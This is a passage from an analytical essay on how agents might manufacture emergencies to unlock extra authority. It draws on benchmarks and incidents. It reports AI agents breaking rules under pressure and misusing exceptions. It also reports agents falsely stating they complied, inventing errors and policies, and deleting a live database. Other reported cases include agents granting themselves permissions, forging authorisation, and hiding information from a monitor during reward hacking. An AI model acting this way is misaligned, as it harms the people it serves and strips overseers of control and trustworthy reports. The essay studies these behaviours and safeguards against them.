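In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt a task many times and adjust it to make the choices that led to high scores more likely. Suppose that early in training the agent clears the disk in time in nine runs out of ten and, by chance, leaves it too late in the tenth. The average score is 99.5. The late run scores 40.5 points above that average and each of the others scores 4.5 points below it, so the adjustment makes the agent slightly more likely to leave it too late again. Over thousands of runs, this can become its usual behavior.

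The agent has a control incentive in the sense introduced earlier, because its objective gives it a reason to influence the storage reading. It can have this incentive without ever thinking of the full disk as an emergency or wanting the money. The outcome under Robinson's split rule would depend on what the agent had in mind when it let the disk fill, and it might not have been thinking about the cap at all.

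An agent can learn the habit this way only if the disk sometimes fills during training and the cap then lifts. But an agent that had never experienced this could reach the same result by reasoning. It might read the spending rule in the company's documents, find its jobs stuck at the cap, and work out that a full disk would lift it. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) assumes a similar motive in its tests of AI agents. Its hypothetical agent breaks a rule when that looks like the quickest way to complete its task, not out of malice. An agent that reasons its way to a full disk may write the plan down, much as Yeo did on his phone, while one acting on a habit from training may leave no written record.

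The storage case is a prediction based on how training works. None of the experiments below rewarded an agent for emergencies during training. They tested parts of this behavior separately, such as breaking a limit under pressure or giving a false account of a failure.

### Breaking rules under pressure

In *PropensityBench*, each agent had two tools for completing its task, and the rules clearly forbade one of them. The permitted tool always returned an error. The researchers then sent up to 12 messages of increasing pressure. Some described a deadline that shrank from more than six months to less than an hour, and others described computing power running out. By the highest level of pressure, the models had used the forbidden tool in 46.9 percent of scenarios on average, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had done so in 79 percent. Without pressure messages, OpenAI's o3 used it in about 2 percent.

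OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 15.8 percent of scenarios when the tool's name sounded dangerous and in 59.3 percent when it sounded harmless, although the warnings about its consequences stayed the same. Giving an emergency power a bland technical name may therefore make misuse more likely.

The 46.9 percent figure probably overstates the effect of pressure, because every new message also gave the agent another chance to give in. A model with a constant 5 percent chance of giving in at each of the 13 levels, including the one without pressure, would have given in at least once in about 49 percent of scenarios.

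*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects better. When its software merely gave agents another turn after they stopped, rule-breaking differed significantly from the baseline in 1 of 24 comparisons. When the software told agents from the start to finish the task, and repeated this whenever they stopped, rule-breaking rose in 21 of 24 comparisons, and 14 of those increases were statistically significant. The test of the extra turn used half as many tasks, so it could have missed small effects.

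Performance targets can have a similar effect. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) tied agents' results to a performance measure in 40 scenarios. Violation rates across 12 models ranged from zero to 62.8 percent, and some models later judged their own actions unethical. In a simulated economy described in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), the cost target eventually fell to 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. Five of the eight models paid the illegal wage and three refused. Agents whose target did not change always obeyed the law, which is good evidence that the tightening target caused the violations.

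*EAIR* (2026) tested a spending cap much like the one in the storage case. Teams of agents handled five customer contacts in a simulated quarter, with a shared cap of $40 on payouts. They exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 episodes. In 47 of those, several agents made payments that were each allowed individually but together went over the cap. Such violations occurred in 26 of 30 episodes under stronger pressure to meet targets and in 21 of 30 under weaker pressure, a difference that chance could easily produce. The agents did not need an emergency to exceed the cap, because each could see the shared limit but failed to apply it to the next payment.

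A brief fault can also prompt an agent to use greater powers. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) includes a case study in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, was enrolling a student when an ordinary tool reported a temporary service failure. The model went straight to an administrator's tool that bypassed all the normal restrictions, although it had other ordinary tools left to try. This was a single run of a small model, so it is weak evidence of how common the behavior is.

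In all of these studies, the researchers supplied the deadline, the target or the fault, so the finding that agents often break rules under pressure is not evidence that they create the pressure.

### Claiming an exception that does not apply

*Unfinished-Bench* comes closer to an exaggerated emergency, because many of its tasks include an emergency option that the agent has no right to use. Lee and colleagues built seven simulated organisations with staff directories, internal documents and chat. In each of 97 scenarios, a user gives an agent an everyday job and leaves. A rule prevents the agent from finishing the job, and everyone who could approve an exception is away, so an agent that follows the rule has to stop short and report back. The emergency option works if the agent selects it, but an internal document allows it only under certain conditions, such as during an open incident,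 none of which hold.

Twelve open models, which anyone can download, broke rules found in internal documents in 32.2 percent of runs. The rate was 43.6 percent when the software pressed them to finish. Under the same pressure, they broke 8.5 percent of rules that the user had stated directly. Individual models varied widely. Under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke rules found in documents in 1 percent of runs, while gpt-oss-120b broke them in nearly 90 percent.

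Ignorance of the rule explains very few of these violations. The rule had appeared on the agent's screen in 99 percent of the violations under pressure that involved documents. In most cases in a smaller sample, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it.

An AI judge then classified 178 violations by agents that had obeyed the rule on the same task without the pressure. In 52 of them, the agent turned to the exception after the normal route failed, and in 11 it used the exception without trying the normal route. Together these are 35 percent of the sample. In 30 percent, the agent stated that the exception applied.

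In one run, Google's Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures and had only one. It tried to sign in another person's name, but the tool blocked it. After an automatic prompt to keep going, it noted that the documents allowed an exception only for payments the bank had returned, and used the exception anyway. It wrote in its final report that it had followed the documentation. When the user had instead told it about the signatures directly, the same model refused to pay, even after six reminders.

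The agents claimed, falsely or mistakenly, that an exception applied, but they did not manufacture an emergency, since they did not cause the missing signature. The 35 percent comes from violations that appeared only under pressure, in tasks that made full success impossible without breaking a rule, so it is not a general rate. The study included no closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company.

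The agents' accounts would be a poor way to trace an emergency to its cause. In 60 of the 178 cases, the final report falsely stated that the agent had complied. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B needed a finance chief's signature on a regulatory filing. It falsely recorded that he had approved the filing by email, then submitted it. The company in the storage case might also get a false answer if it asked its agent why the disk had filled. The company would need logs that the agent cannot edit to have the 30 percent chance of tracing the cause.

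### Inventing failures, policies and deadlines

An agent can also describe an emergency that does not exist. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes an incident during a test of a banking agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A user demanded information and threatened that the agent's connection would "die". The agent replied with what looked like a software error, and did so twice more when the user persisted. It continued normally once the user offered a one-time password.

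The researchers found no such errors in their system. This matters because the messages closely resemble the output of a common programming tool when a request fails. The memory addresses printed in the paper also contain the letter *w*, which cannot appear in a real address, and this supports the view that the model made the messages up.

The researchers then set up conversations in which software rules stopped the agent from doing what the customer asked. A second model played the customer, who grew steadily more frustrated. In stages, the researchers removed the agent's honest options, such as admitting to being an AI or citing policy. During 360 turns with those options available, the agent invented no failures. With some or all of them removed, it invented failures in six of eight 60-turn sessions, on between 1 and 30 turns in each. In one session, it blamed a delayed hand-off between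 two computer systems, although its instructions mentioned no such systems.

The experiments used a single older model, and earlier stages had allowed it to offer plausible explanations and hinted at how. In the harshest stage, its instructions also contained fragments of error messages, which it completed. The hints alone did not cause it to invent failures, because they were also present in the 360 turns without invented failures. The study therefore suggests that agents are more likely to invent a failure when they have no honest way to explain that they cannot help.

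All of these inventions excused the agent from acting, and none gained it any authority. But the same false reports could gain it authority in a company where a system failure loosens the agent's limits. For example, a made-up "billing module timeout" could let the agent skip a customer's identity check. A company can prevent this by relying on a monitor outside the agent to detect failures.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) addresses a common objection to such experiments, that the model may have been mistaken rather than deceptive. Its test covers eight kinds of customer service, including airline refunds and insurance claims. Before each conversation, the model answered a neutral question about what the customer was owed, and only cases it answered correctly counted. The model then received a business reason to deny the claim, but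 no instruction to lie.

Across 18 models, false claims appeared in about a quarter of cases on average, ranging from none for GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 to about 54 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Inventing a policy was the most common tactic in five of the eight kinds of service, although that count also includes lies the researchers instructed the models to tell.

The evidence on invented deadlines is weaker because the neutral question showed only that the model knew what the customer was owed, not whether it knew that a deadline or fee was false. The researchers compared the claims about deadlines and fees with conversations in which the agent had no reason to lie. The experiment shows that a business incentive alone can lead some agents to deny something they had just stated correctly, but it did not test whether they would do so to gain powers of their own.

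Among the 11 models that lied most, the lies they told without being instructed to succeeded about 18 percent of the time with a wary simulated customer and 58 percent with a trusting one, though the models lied about equally often to both. A manager who has come to trust an agent's alarms may therefore be easier to mislead, even if the agent is no more likely to raise a false one.

### Damage and false explanations in real use

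In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was testing the agent and had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version would not work, but he tried it and recovered the data. He thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the option.

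The agent later said that it had "panicked" when it saw empty query results. This is weak evidence of why it deleted the database, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its conduct without any record of the cause. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) adds that the agent fabricated data to cover up the error. But the entry's summary is AI-generated, and the entry reports permanent data loss even though Lemkin recovered the data.

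The Replit agent caused real damage and described it as worse than it was, both of which would also happen in a manufactured emergency. If Replit had given its agent wider access whenever data seemed unrecoverable, the agent's false statement that the data was lost could have unlocked that access. But there was no such rule, and there is no report that the agent asked for more authority. The deletion looks more like the faulty clean-up script than the full disk that gains the agent wider access.

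Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) report many more incidents in *Scheming in the wild*. They searched the social network X for conversations with AI systems that users had posted between October 2025 and March 2026, and counted 698 incidents of apparent misalignment or concealment. Some involved damage, as when Google's coding tool Antigravity misread a request to clear a cache and deleted a user's entire drive, including years of photographs.

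In other cases, AI systems gave users false accounts. One agent sent its user alerts about supposed viral opportunities, with invented view counts, and kept doing so after the user caught it. The chatbot Grok spent months telling a user about review queues and 48-to-72-hour waits that did not exist. The agent invented urgency and Grok invented delays, but neither gained new powers as a result.

In several incidents, agents exceeded their limits without citing any emergency:

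- A Gemini agent edited a settings file to give itself permission to change files that it could only read.
- An agent that had lost its access to the chat service Discord took over another agent's account to keep posting.
- A coding agent got past an app's free limits by adding a paid subscription to the live database.
- Claude wrote itself a message authorising the release of a website, released it, and then said that the user had written the message.

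The forged message is the closest of these to a false claim of authority, but it imitated ordinary consent. An agent that can take a permission directly has little need for an emergency, so manufacturing one is useful mainly where the direct routes are secure but the emergency exception can be abused.

The count of 698 is only a rough guide. Users chose what to post, an AI model scored the posts, and 516 of the incidents received the lowest qualifying score. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, but more people were also using agents, and more may have been looking for such behaviour.

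### Alarms to outsiders

An agent might also warn the police, a regulator or the press about an emergency. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes SnitchBench, a test of how often agents contact authorities or journalists after seeing evidence of serious harm. Because the test supplies that evidence, it cannot measure how often agents raise false alarms. That would require scenarios with innocent or ambiguous evidence. An agent that contacts the police gains no authority itself, although it may cause officers to use theirs.

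In the highest-scoring incident that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found, an agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for anything like this post. The post put pressure on the person who controlled access, but it alleged unfairness rather than an emergency.

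### Whether an agent has ever manufactured an emergency

There appears to be no documented case of an AI agent in real use deliberately creating an emergency to gain authority. A convincing case would need evidence that the agent caused the danger or knowingly let it develop, that the danger gave the agent new powers, and that the prospect of those powers influenced what it did. Replit's agent caused damage but does not meet the other two requirements. The agents in *Unfinished-Bench* misused exceptions but did not create the problems they faced.

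*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 20 simulated scenarios and counted a failure only when an agent both achieved a harmful aim and evaded monitoring. In one group of scenarios, agents try to undermine other agents to gain an advantage. This resembles a manufactured emergency because the agent does harm for its own benefit, but the paper's definition of the group does not involve an emergency that frees the agent from a limit.

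Across all the scenarios, the models' average failure rates correlated at 0.84 with a score that combined harmful motives, dangerous capabilities and skill at evading monitoring. That figure pools many kinds of misconduct, so it is not evidence of how often agents would manufacture an emergency. Simulations built around a harmful aim are also better at showing what agents can do than what they would do in ordinary work.

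The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring. The search of X could find only what users had noticed and thought worth posting. A disk that filled overnight, followed by a large bill, would look like an ordinary mishap, and the company would hold the only logs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for behaviours including power-seeking and deception, but did not separately list causing the condition that lifts a limit. Researchers could test for this directly by giving agents a trigger they can influence and comparing how often it is met when it brings extra authority and when it brings nothing.

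## Writing emergency triggers that are hard to manufacture

A drafter can try to prevent the claimant from producing the trigger, so that a court would not have to establish motive afterwards. Financial markets have dealt with this problem openly, because investors who held insurance against a company's default have paid the company to default.

### Paying a company to default

A *credit default swap* works much like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if a named company has a "credit event", such as missing a debt payment. The *DC Review Report* (2024) from ISDA, the trade body for these contracts, says a credit event should correspond to a significant decline in the company's creditworthiness. A missed payment is a convenient trigger because outsiders can easily confirm it. But the company decides whether to pay, so a swap buyer can offer it something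 in return for not paying.

In 2013 the Spanish gambling company Codere was running out of cash. Its bonds were trading at 54.5 cents on the dollar, according to BSIC's *The CDS Market*, an article from a student finance society. The investment firms Blackstone and Canyon Partners lent Codere $100 million on favourable terms, and in exchange Codere missed an interest payment. The missed payment let holders of credit default swaps collect 45.5 cents for every dollar of debt they had insured, at the expense of the firms that had sold the swaps.

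The earlier condition for manufacture, that the gain must exceed the cost plus the expected penalty, applies well here. If a fund lends $100 million for five years at five percentage points below the market rate, the discount costs it about $25 million. If nobody can punish the fund, it profits if its swaps bring in more than that.

Hovnanian, a New Jersey homebuilder, was in better financial health than Codere. IFR's *Investors cry foul over Blackstone's CDS fraud* reported a lawsuit's allegation that GSO, Blackstone's credit arm, had offered Hovnanian a loan well below market rates, but only if it defaulted on an existing bond. Hovnanian would miss a payment to its own subsidiary, so no outside lender would lose money. Kramer Levin's *Unconventional CDS Credit Events Hovnanian Enterprises* explained that any missed payment of $1 million or more triggered the standard swap contract. A company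 could therefore trigger the swaps with a missed payment too small to give its other lenders the right to demand their money early.

A default by a healthy company normally pays swap holders little. The payout is the gap between a bond's face value and the market price of the cheapest qualifying bond, and a healthy company's bonds trade near face value. GlobalCapital's *Do credit default swaps need a rethink?* reported that Hovnanian had also issued notes to GSO that were allegedly designed to inflate the payout. A new bond on terms investors dislike will trade cheaply even if the company is sound, so the parties could influence both whether the swaps paid and how much.

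Solus, an investment firm that stood to lose, sued. In January 2018 a federal judge in New York refused to block the deal while the case continued. In April the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, warned that intentional defaults could amount to market manipulation (Scigliuzzo 2018, *CFTC steps into debate on voluntary defaults*). GSO then settled with Solus, and no credit event took place.

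GSO's expert witness had argued that arranged defaults would not ruin the market, because sellers could charge more to cover the risk. He also said that such opportunities had attracted new traders, according to Mondaq's *CDS Market Integrity After Hovnanian*. His argument is reasonable for a market of professionals who can refuse to sell, but it does not apply to emergency powers, because citizens cannot charge their government a higher premium when it seems likely to provoke a crisis.

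### Requiring a real decline

In July 2019 ISDA offered traders an optional clause called the Credit Deterioration Requirement. Under the *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement* (2019), a missed payment does not count as a trigger unless it directly or indirectly results from, or results in, a decline in the company's creditworthiness or financial condition. The clause therefore requires a causal link between the decline and the missed payment, not just poor financial health at the time.

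A committee of banks and investment funds decides whether the link exists. Under ISDA's guidance, no single sign is decisive, but the committee should be suspicious if the company had enough cash, paid soon after the deadline, or owed the money only to its own affiliates. An arrangement whose essential purpose is to trigger swaps also counts against the claim. Evidence of a real decline includes an earlier announcement of financial distress or a failed attempt to refinance.

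The words "or results in" are meant for cases such as a computer fault that stops a payment and leads lenders to call in their loans. Read literally, they also cover a company that misses a payment on purpose and does itself serious damage. The guidance on arrangements might catch such a company, but the committee has no duty to investigate and may presume a real decline unless it has information to the contrary. The clause therefore works best against painless defaults like the one planned for Hovnanian, while a secret arrangement that hurt the company would be harder to catch.

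ISDA also made an exception for rescues. Lenders who hold swaps may block a plan to save a company if it would make their swaps worthless. If the company is otherwise likely to go bankrupt, a default arranged to get those lenders' support should generally still count. An arrangement like Codere's might therefore qualify today if it were part of a genuine restructuring.

ISDA admits that the new clause may exclude missed payments that nobody arranged but that had some cause other than financial decline. Mondaq's *ISDA's CDS Consultation* warned that the proposal would add discretion, subjectivity and uncertainty to the committee's work. Adding "unless the claimant caused it" to an emergency power has the same drawbacks, and whoever applies the clause may have only minutes for an inquiry that a credit committee can spread over weeks.

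### Triggers that an outsider measures

*Parametric insurance* pays when an instrument reading crosses a set level, whatever the policyholder has lost, so the insurer can pay without inspecting damage or determining its cause. For example, a hurricane policy might pay if the wind at a named weather station reaches 180 kilometres an hour. Policyholders can't trigger a payment themselves because they can't influence the wind speed.

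But the reading may not match the loss, a problem insurers call *basis risk*. Jamaica had $150 million of cover through a World Bank bond that paid according to a storm's path and central air pressure. Hurricane Beryl damaged the island in July 2024, but the pressure was not low enough to trigger a payment. Hurricane Melissa was far stronger when it struck in October 2025, and the bond paid in full.

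If an emergency trigger depends on an outside measurement, the instrument needs protection, because someone who cannot change the conditions being measured may still be able to falsify the reading. In 2016 and 2017, two Colorado ranchers tampered with rain gauges so that federal insurance against low rainfall would pay out. Both went to prison, and they agreed to pay about $6.6 million in total.

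Whether basis risk is worth accepting depends on how often claimants would otherwise manufacture the trigger. Suppose a province expects 10 real emergencies in a decade, and a measured trigger would miss two of them at a cost of $5 million each, or $10 million in total. If officials applying a looser trigger would recognise all 10 but also invite one manufactured emergency costing $30 million, the measured trigger is better. If an emergency were manufactured only once a century, the average cost would be $3 million per decade, and the looser trigger would be better.

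### Three drafting choices

A drafter's first option is a trigger the claimant cannot influence, as in a hurricane policy. This suits dangers with a clear physical measure, but riots and cyberattacks have none. A drafter who uses the closest available number instead will miss real emergencies and may reward whoever can change that number.

Another approach is to have a different party declare the emergency. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) applies this to AI agents. In its design, software sits between the agent and the company's systems, and only a certified human operator can sign an emergency override. The software checks the signature, confirms that the emergency policy allows the action, sends an alert and keeps a permanent record. The agent never holds the emergency credentials. This stops the agent from declaring a false emergency by itself, but it could still cause a real one,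 which the operator would then honestly declare. To guard against that, the operator would also have to ask what caused the emergency, as the credit committees now do.

The party that declares an emergency needs to be independent as well as formally separate. Members of the credit committees come from firms that trade in the market they rule on. In May 2025 the lawyer who had led a review of the committees said that regulators wanted them "completely independent", according to IFR's *Regulators keen to make CDS panel 'completely independent'* (2025). Two months later ISDA created a separate body to oversee them (Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, 2025). The new body's members must disclose conflicts of interest and stand aside where appropriate, according to the law firm Ashurst.

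An independent ruling on whether a trigger has been met can take time. When a committee split over whether a restructuring at the packaging company Ardagh was a credit event, it referred the question to an outside panel, the first such referral in almost a decade. Jones Day's *Important Guidance on Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025) reports that the panel ruled on 15 December 2025 that the event had occurred by 7 October. A flooded town can't wait ten weeks for an answer, as swap holders can.

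A drafter can also remove the claimant's benefit from the exception. The Sicilian volunteers would have had no financial reason to invent fires if they had earned the same wage on quiet days. ISDA's supplement partly does this with an optional rule on bonds issued well below face value. Suppose a company issues a bond with a face value of $100 for $50, and it trades at $40. Without the rule, a swap holder could use the bond to gain $60 for each $100 insured. With the rule, the bond counts as only $50 of debt, so the holder needs two of them, costing $80, to cover the same $100 and gains $20. The rule does not reduce the payout on a bond that the company exchanged for old debt of equal face value.

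Removing the benefit can also remove the motive to respond to real emergencies. A volunteer who earns nothing extra may not respond, and an official who gains no useful power from a declaration may put it off. Some benefits also can't be separated from the task, since a government that needs soldiers for a flood will have those soldiers under its command.

| Drafting choice | What it gives up | How a claimant might still get round it |
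|---|---|---|
| A trigger the claimant cannot influence | Real emergencies that the measurement misses | Tampering with the instrument |
| A different party to declare it | Speed, and sometimes expertise | Causing a real emergency, or misleading the declarer |
| No benefit to the claimant | Some of the motive to respond | Finding an indirect benefit the drafter overlooked |

### Drawing the incentive

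AI researchers have a method for finding incentives of this kind before they train an agent. A *causal influence diagram* shows each variable as a point and each causal effect as an arrow. For an agent whose limits loosen in an emergency, the simplest version has two routes from action to reward:

- action → trigger → reward
- action → ordinary work → reward

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, gave a precise meaning to the control incentive, the reason an agent may have to influence a particular variable. Take an agent that already acts in the best way for its reward. Now imagine that the trigger alone responds as if the agent had done something else, while everything else stays the same. If this changes the expected reward for every optimal way of acting, the agent has a control incentive on the trigger. In symbols, with U for the reward and X for the trigger, the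 condition is

E[U when X is as it would be under another action] ≠ E[U].

In the storage case, the agent earned 140 points by letting the disk fill, 80 of them after the spending cap lifted. The same conduct would have earned 60 if the cap had stayed in place, as it would have if the agent had cleared the disk. Because these totals differ, the control incentive exists.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the action through that variable to the reward. A drafter can check for such a path without knowing any of the numbers, but has to know which variables affect which. The check doesn't show how strong the incentive is, or whether the agent would gain by meeting the trigger or by avoiding it.

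On the diagram, a trigger the agent cannot influence removes the arrow from action to trigger, and taking away the benefit removes the arrow from trigger to reward. Either change breaks the path from action to reward. Having someone else declare the emergency only makes the path longer, because the agent's action still affects what the declarer sees, and the declaration still affects the reward.

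### Objectives that ignore the trigger

Sometimes a designer cannot remove either arrow from the world. The agent has to manage the disk, and extra money helps it finish jobs. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed removing the path from the agent's score instead. The designer marks a variable as *delicate*, meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Training then scores each action as though the delicate variable had the value it would have had under some default action.

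They illustrated this with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push that person into a river. An agent with an ordinary objective pushes the person and earns 10 points. If the person's position is marked as delicate, training scores every action as though the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

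If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. It will use an emergency that arises independently but has no incentive to create one, which is close to what the drafter of an emergency exception wants. It will also use an emergency it caused by accident. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10 percent of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by mistake and then took the short path, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43. A company that dislikes this result could withdraw the extra authority after an accident, but that would leave a real emergency without a response.

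The choice of which variable to mark matters because an objective that ignores too much can remove the incentive to prevent an emergency along with the incentive to manufacture one. In the storage case, marking the lifting of the cap gives the right result, because clearing the disk scores 95 and letting it fill scores 60. Suppose the designer instead marks the amount of free storage, and clearing the disk takes time that could have gone to five jobs. The score then ignores the slowdown from a full disk as well as the extra money. Neglecting the disk scores 100 and clearing it scores 95, so the agent lets it fill.

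The designer also has to set the default, and can do this by simulating a trustworthy agent, writing a rule for how the variable normally changes, or freezing the variable at its present value. Beyond a single step, the designer cannot determine the true effect along one path from experiments alone, and needs a simulator or further assumptions.

The researchers also tested the method on simulated recommendation systems, treating users' preferences as delicate. It slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, and added less than 15 percent to training time. But preferences still drifted somewhat, even with random recommendations, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Removing an agent's incentive to cause harm makes it safe only if the agent is unlikely to cause harm as a side effect.

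### Rewarding approval instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, dealt with plans that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to set up a situation now and profit from it later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", cuts that link. An overseer looks at each step and judges how useful it seems for the future, without seeing how it turns out. The two methods score an action as follows:

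- ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

On a causal influence diagram, a MONA agent has a control incentive on the immediate state, reward and approval but none on later ones. An agent that let its disk fill would be rewarded according to how the overseer judged leaving the disk alone, with no credit for jobs it finished after the cap lifted.

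The experiment closest to a manufactured trigger takes place in a small grid world. An agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the session when it detects the box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the original study's data and found that after ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time and did the intended task 7.7 percent of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the task 99.9 percent of the time.

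Google DeepMind also tested MONA on language models based on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so its measured score rose while its programs did badly on tests it had not seen. MONA produced lower measured scores and better programs, although both methods used the same rewards.

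In another task, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made the loan decision from the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. With MONA, changing the nationality made little difference to the decisions.

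The approval must not depend on results. When the researchers had a frozen copy of a model finish the loan task and used its result as the approval, the agent went back to hiding nationality in the summary. An overseer who approves a step because the last few emergencies ended well would restore the incentive in the same way.

MONA also reduces performance, since an agent cannot learn a good plan whose value its overseer does not recognize. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of the time, but recommended exploring it for much more capable ones. Its protection also depends on how much an agent can do in one step. If the agent can fill the disk and spend the extra money within one step, MONA does not separate the two.

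Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a simple learned one, which is closer to what a company would have. His best run showed no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because the run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat.

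### Mistakes, neglect and misled approvers

None of these training methods prevents honest mistakes. A faulty clean-up script fills the disk whether or not the agent benefits, so the company still needs tests, backups and a limit on how much extra authority the exception gives the agent.

Short-sighted training is especially likely to encourage neglect. Clearing a disk takes time now to prevent trouble later, so an agent that learns only from immediate reward and approval will skip it unless the overseer notices and penalizes the omission. The MONA paper acknowledges a general form of this problem, in which an agent stumbles into a harmful plan because the first step happens to earn immediate reward. The paper argues that this is much less dangerous than deliberate planning, which is probably right for elaborate schemes. But an agent can let a danger grow without any plan, so an overseer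 should score upkeep explicitly.

The agent also still has an incentive to influence the overseer. Convincing the overseer that a step is useful earns approval whether or not the claim is true, and the path test does not distinguish the two cases. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that honest and manipulative conduct both affect the overseer's decision through what the overseer observes, so the diagram shows a control incentive in both cases. To separate them, a designer has to reward the accuracy of the overseer's information for its own sake.

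Recent experiments with AI judges suggest that agents readily learn to exploit approvers. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a learned judge scored each of a model's replies in a conversation. The model's scores kept rising, while its results on a separate benchmark improved at first and then fell. This happened whether training covered single replies or whole conversations, and the model learned some of the same tricks in both cases, such as putting several questions into one reply.

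Changing the format of the judge's task may not reduce exploitation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested a judge that chose between two solutions, and models learned to exploit it faster than a judge that assessed single solutions. Making the model set out its work in short numbered steps eventually made exploitation worse. Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of the judge, did reduce it. For an emergency exception, this suggests having a second system argue that the emergency is false or that the agent caused it.

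An adviser can also gradually gain influence over its approver. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an adviser that can give up some reward now to gain influence over the person it advises. On a scale from 0 to 1, its influence settles at about 0.33 if it values the next round's reward at 60 percent of this round's, and at about 0.89 if it values it at 90 percent. Training an adviser to favor immediate reward should therefore limit this kind of influence, but only if the adviser has to give up reward to gain it. If it doesn't, how far ahead the adviser looks makes no difference in the model. This may be the case when an overseer comes to trust an agent because its routine advice is good.

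## Enforcing the ban on self-created necessity against AI agents

Training can weaken an agent's incentive to cause an emergency, but the agent will still contribute to some through mistakes or oversights. Somebody will then have to decide whether it may use the exception anyway. In the storage case, the spending cap lifts when free storage falls below 5 percent. A ban on self-created necessity would keep the cap in place if the agent had helped to fill the disk.

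A company could write such a ban into its own software without a change in the law, because it is free to set any conditions on its agents' budgets. A court could apply the ban only to someone the law recognises as a defendant. Both the company and the court would have to determine who the claimant is, whether the claimant contributed to the emergency, and whether fault matters.

### Who the claimant is

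In court today, the claimant would be a person or a company. O'Keefe (2025) writes in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that the law imposes duties on persons, so telling an AI system to follow it is a bit like telling a cow to. Ayres and Balkin (2024) agree in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that AI programs are not themselves the responsible actors.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes making AI agents "legal actors", which would have duties but not necessarily rights. It argues that if a knife could tell that somebody was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. The agent's developers and users would also remain responsible.

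A company writing its own rule must decide whether the ban applies when one copy of an agent creates a shortage and another copy cites it. Suppose one copy fills the disk at midnight and ends its session. At 2 a.m. a fresh copy starts work, finds 4 percent of the storage free, and asks for more money.

- If only the running copy counts as the claimant, the fresh copy has done nothing wrong, and anyone could escape the ban by restarting the agent.
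- If the model counts, the ban would also catch copies that work for unrelated companies.
- If the operator counts, whatever one of its agents did counts against all of them.
- If the developer counts, the operator could lose the exception because of training it had no part in.

The operator is the most sensible choice for deciding whether the cap lifts, because it started both copies, holds their records and can stop them. The *Enron* tribunal similarly held Argentina answerable for the policies of successive governments. Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, supports the same conclusion. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes O'Keefe and colleagues as saying that agency law is partly meant to stop people from profiting while their agents' wrongdoing harms others.

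A rule that treats the operator as the claimant misses emergencies that an outsider creates. For example, a cloud provider's agent might fill a customer's disk with files so that the customer's agent will buy more storage. The customer would have done nothing wrong, and the provider would profit without claiming an exception. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) offers mathematical tools for assessing blame and intent among several agents, including coalitions, but an investigator would still need logs from both companies.

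### What counts as a contribution

Lawyers usually ask whether the harm would have happened *but for* the defendant's act. This test fails when a second cause would have produced the same harm. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore fails the but-for test, even though we still want to call it the cause.

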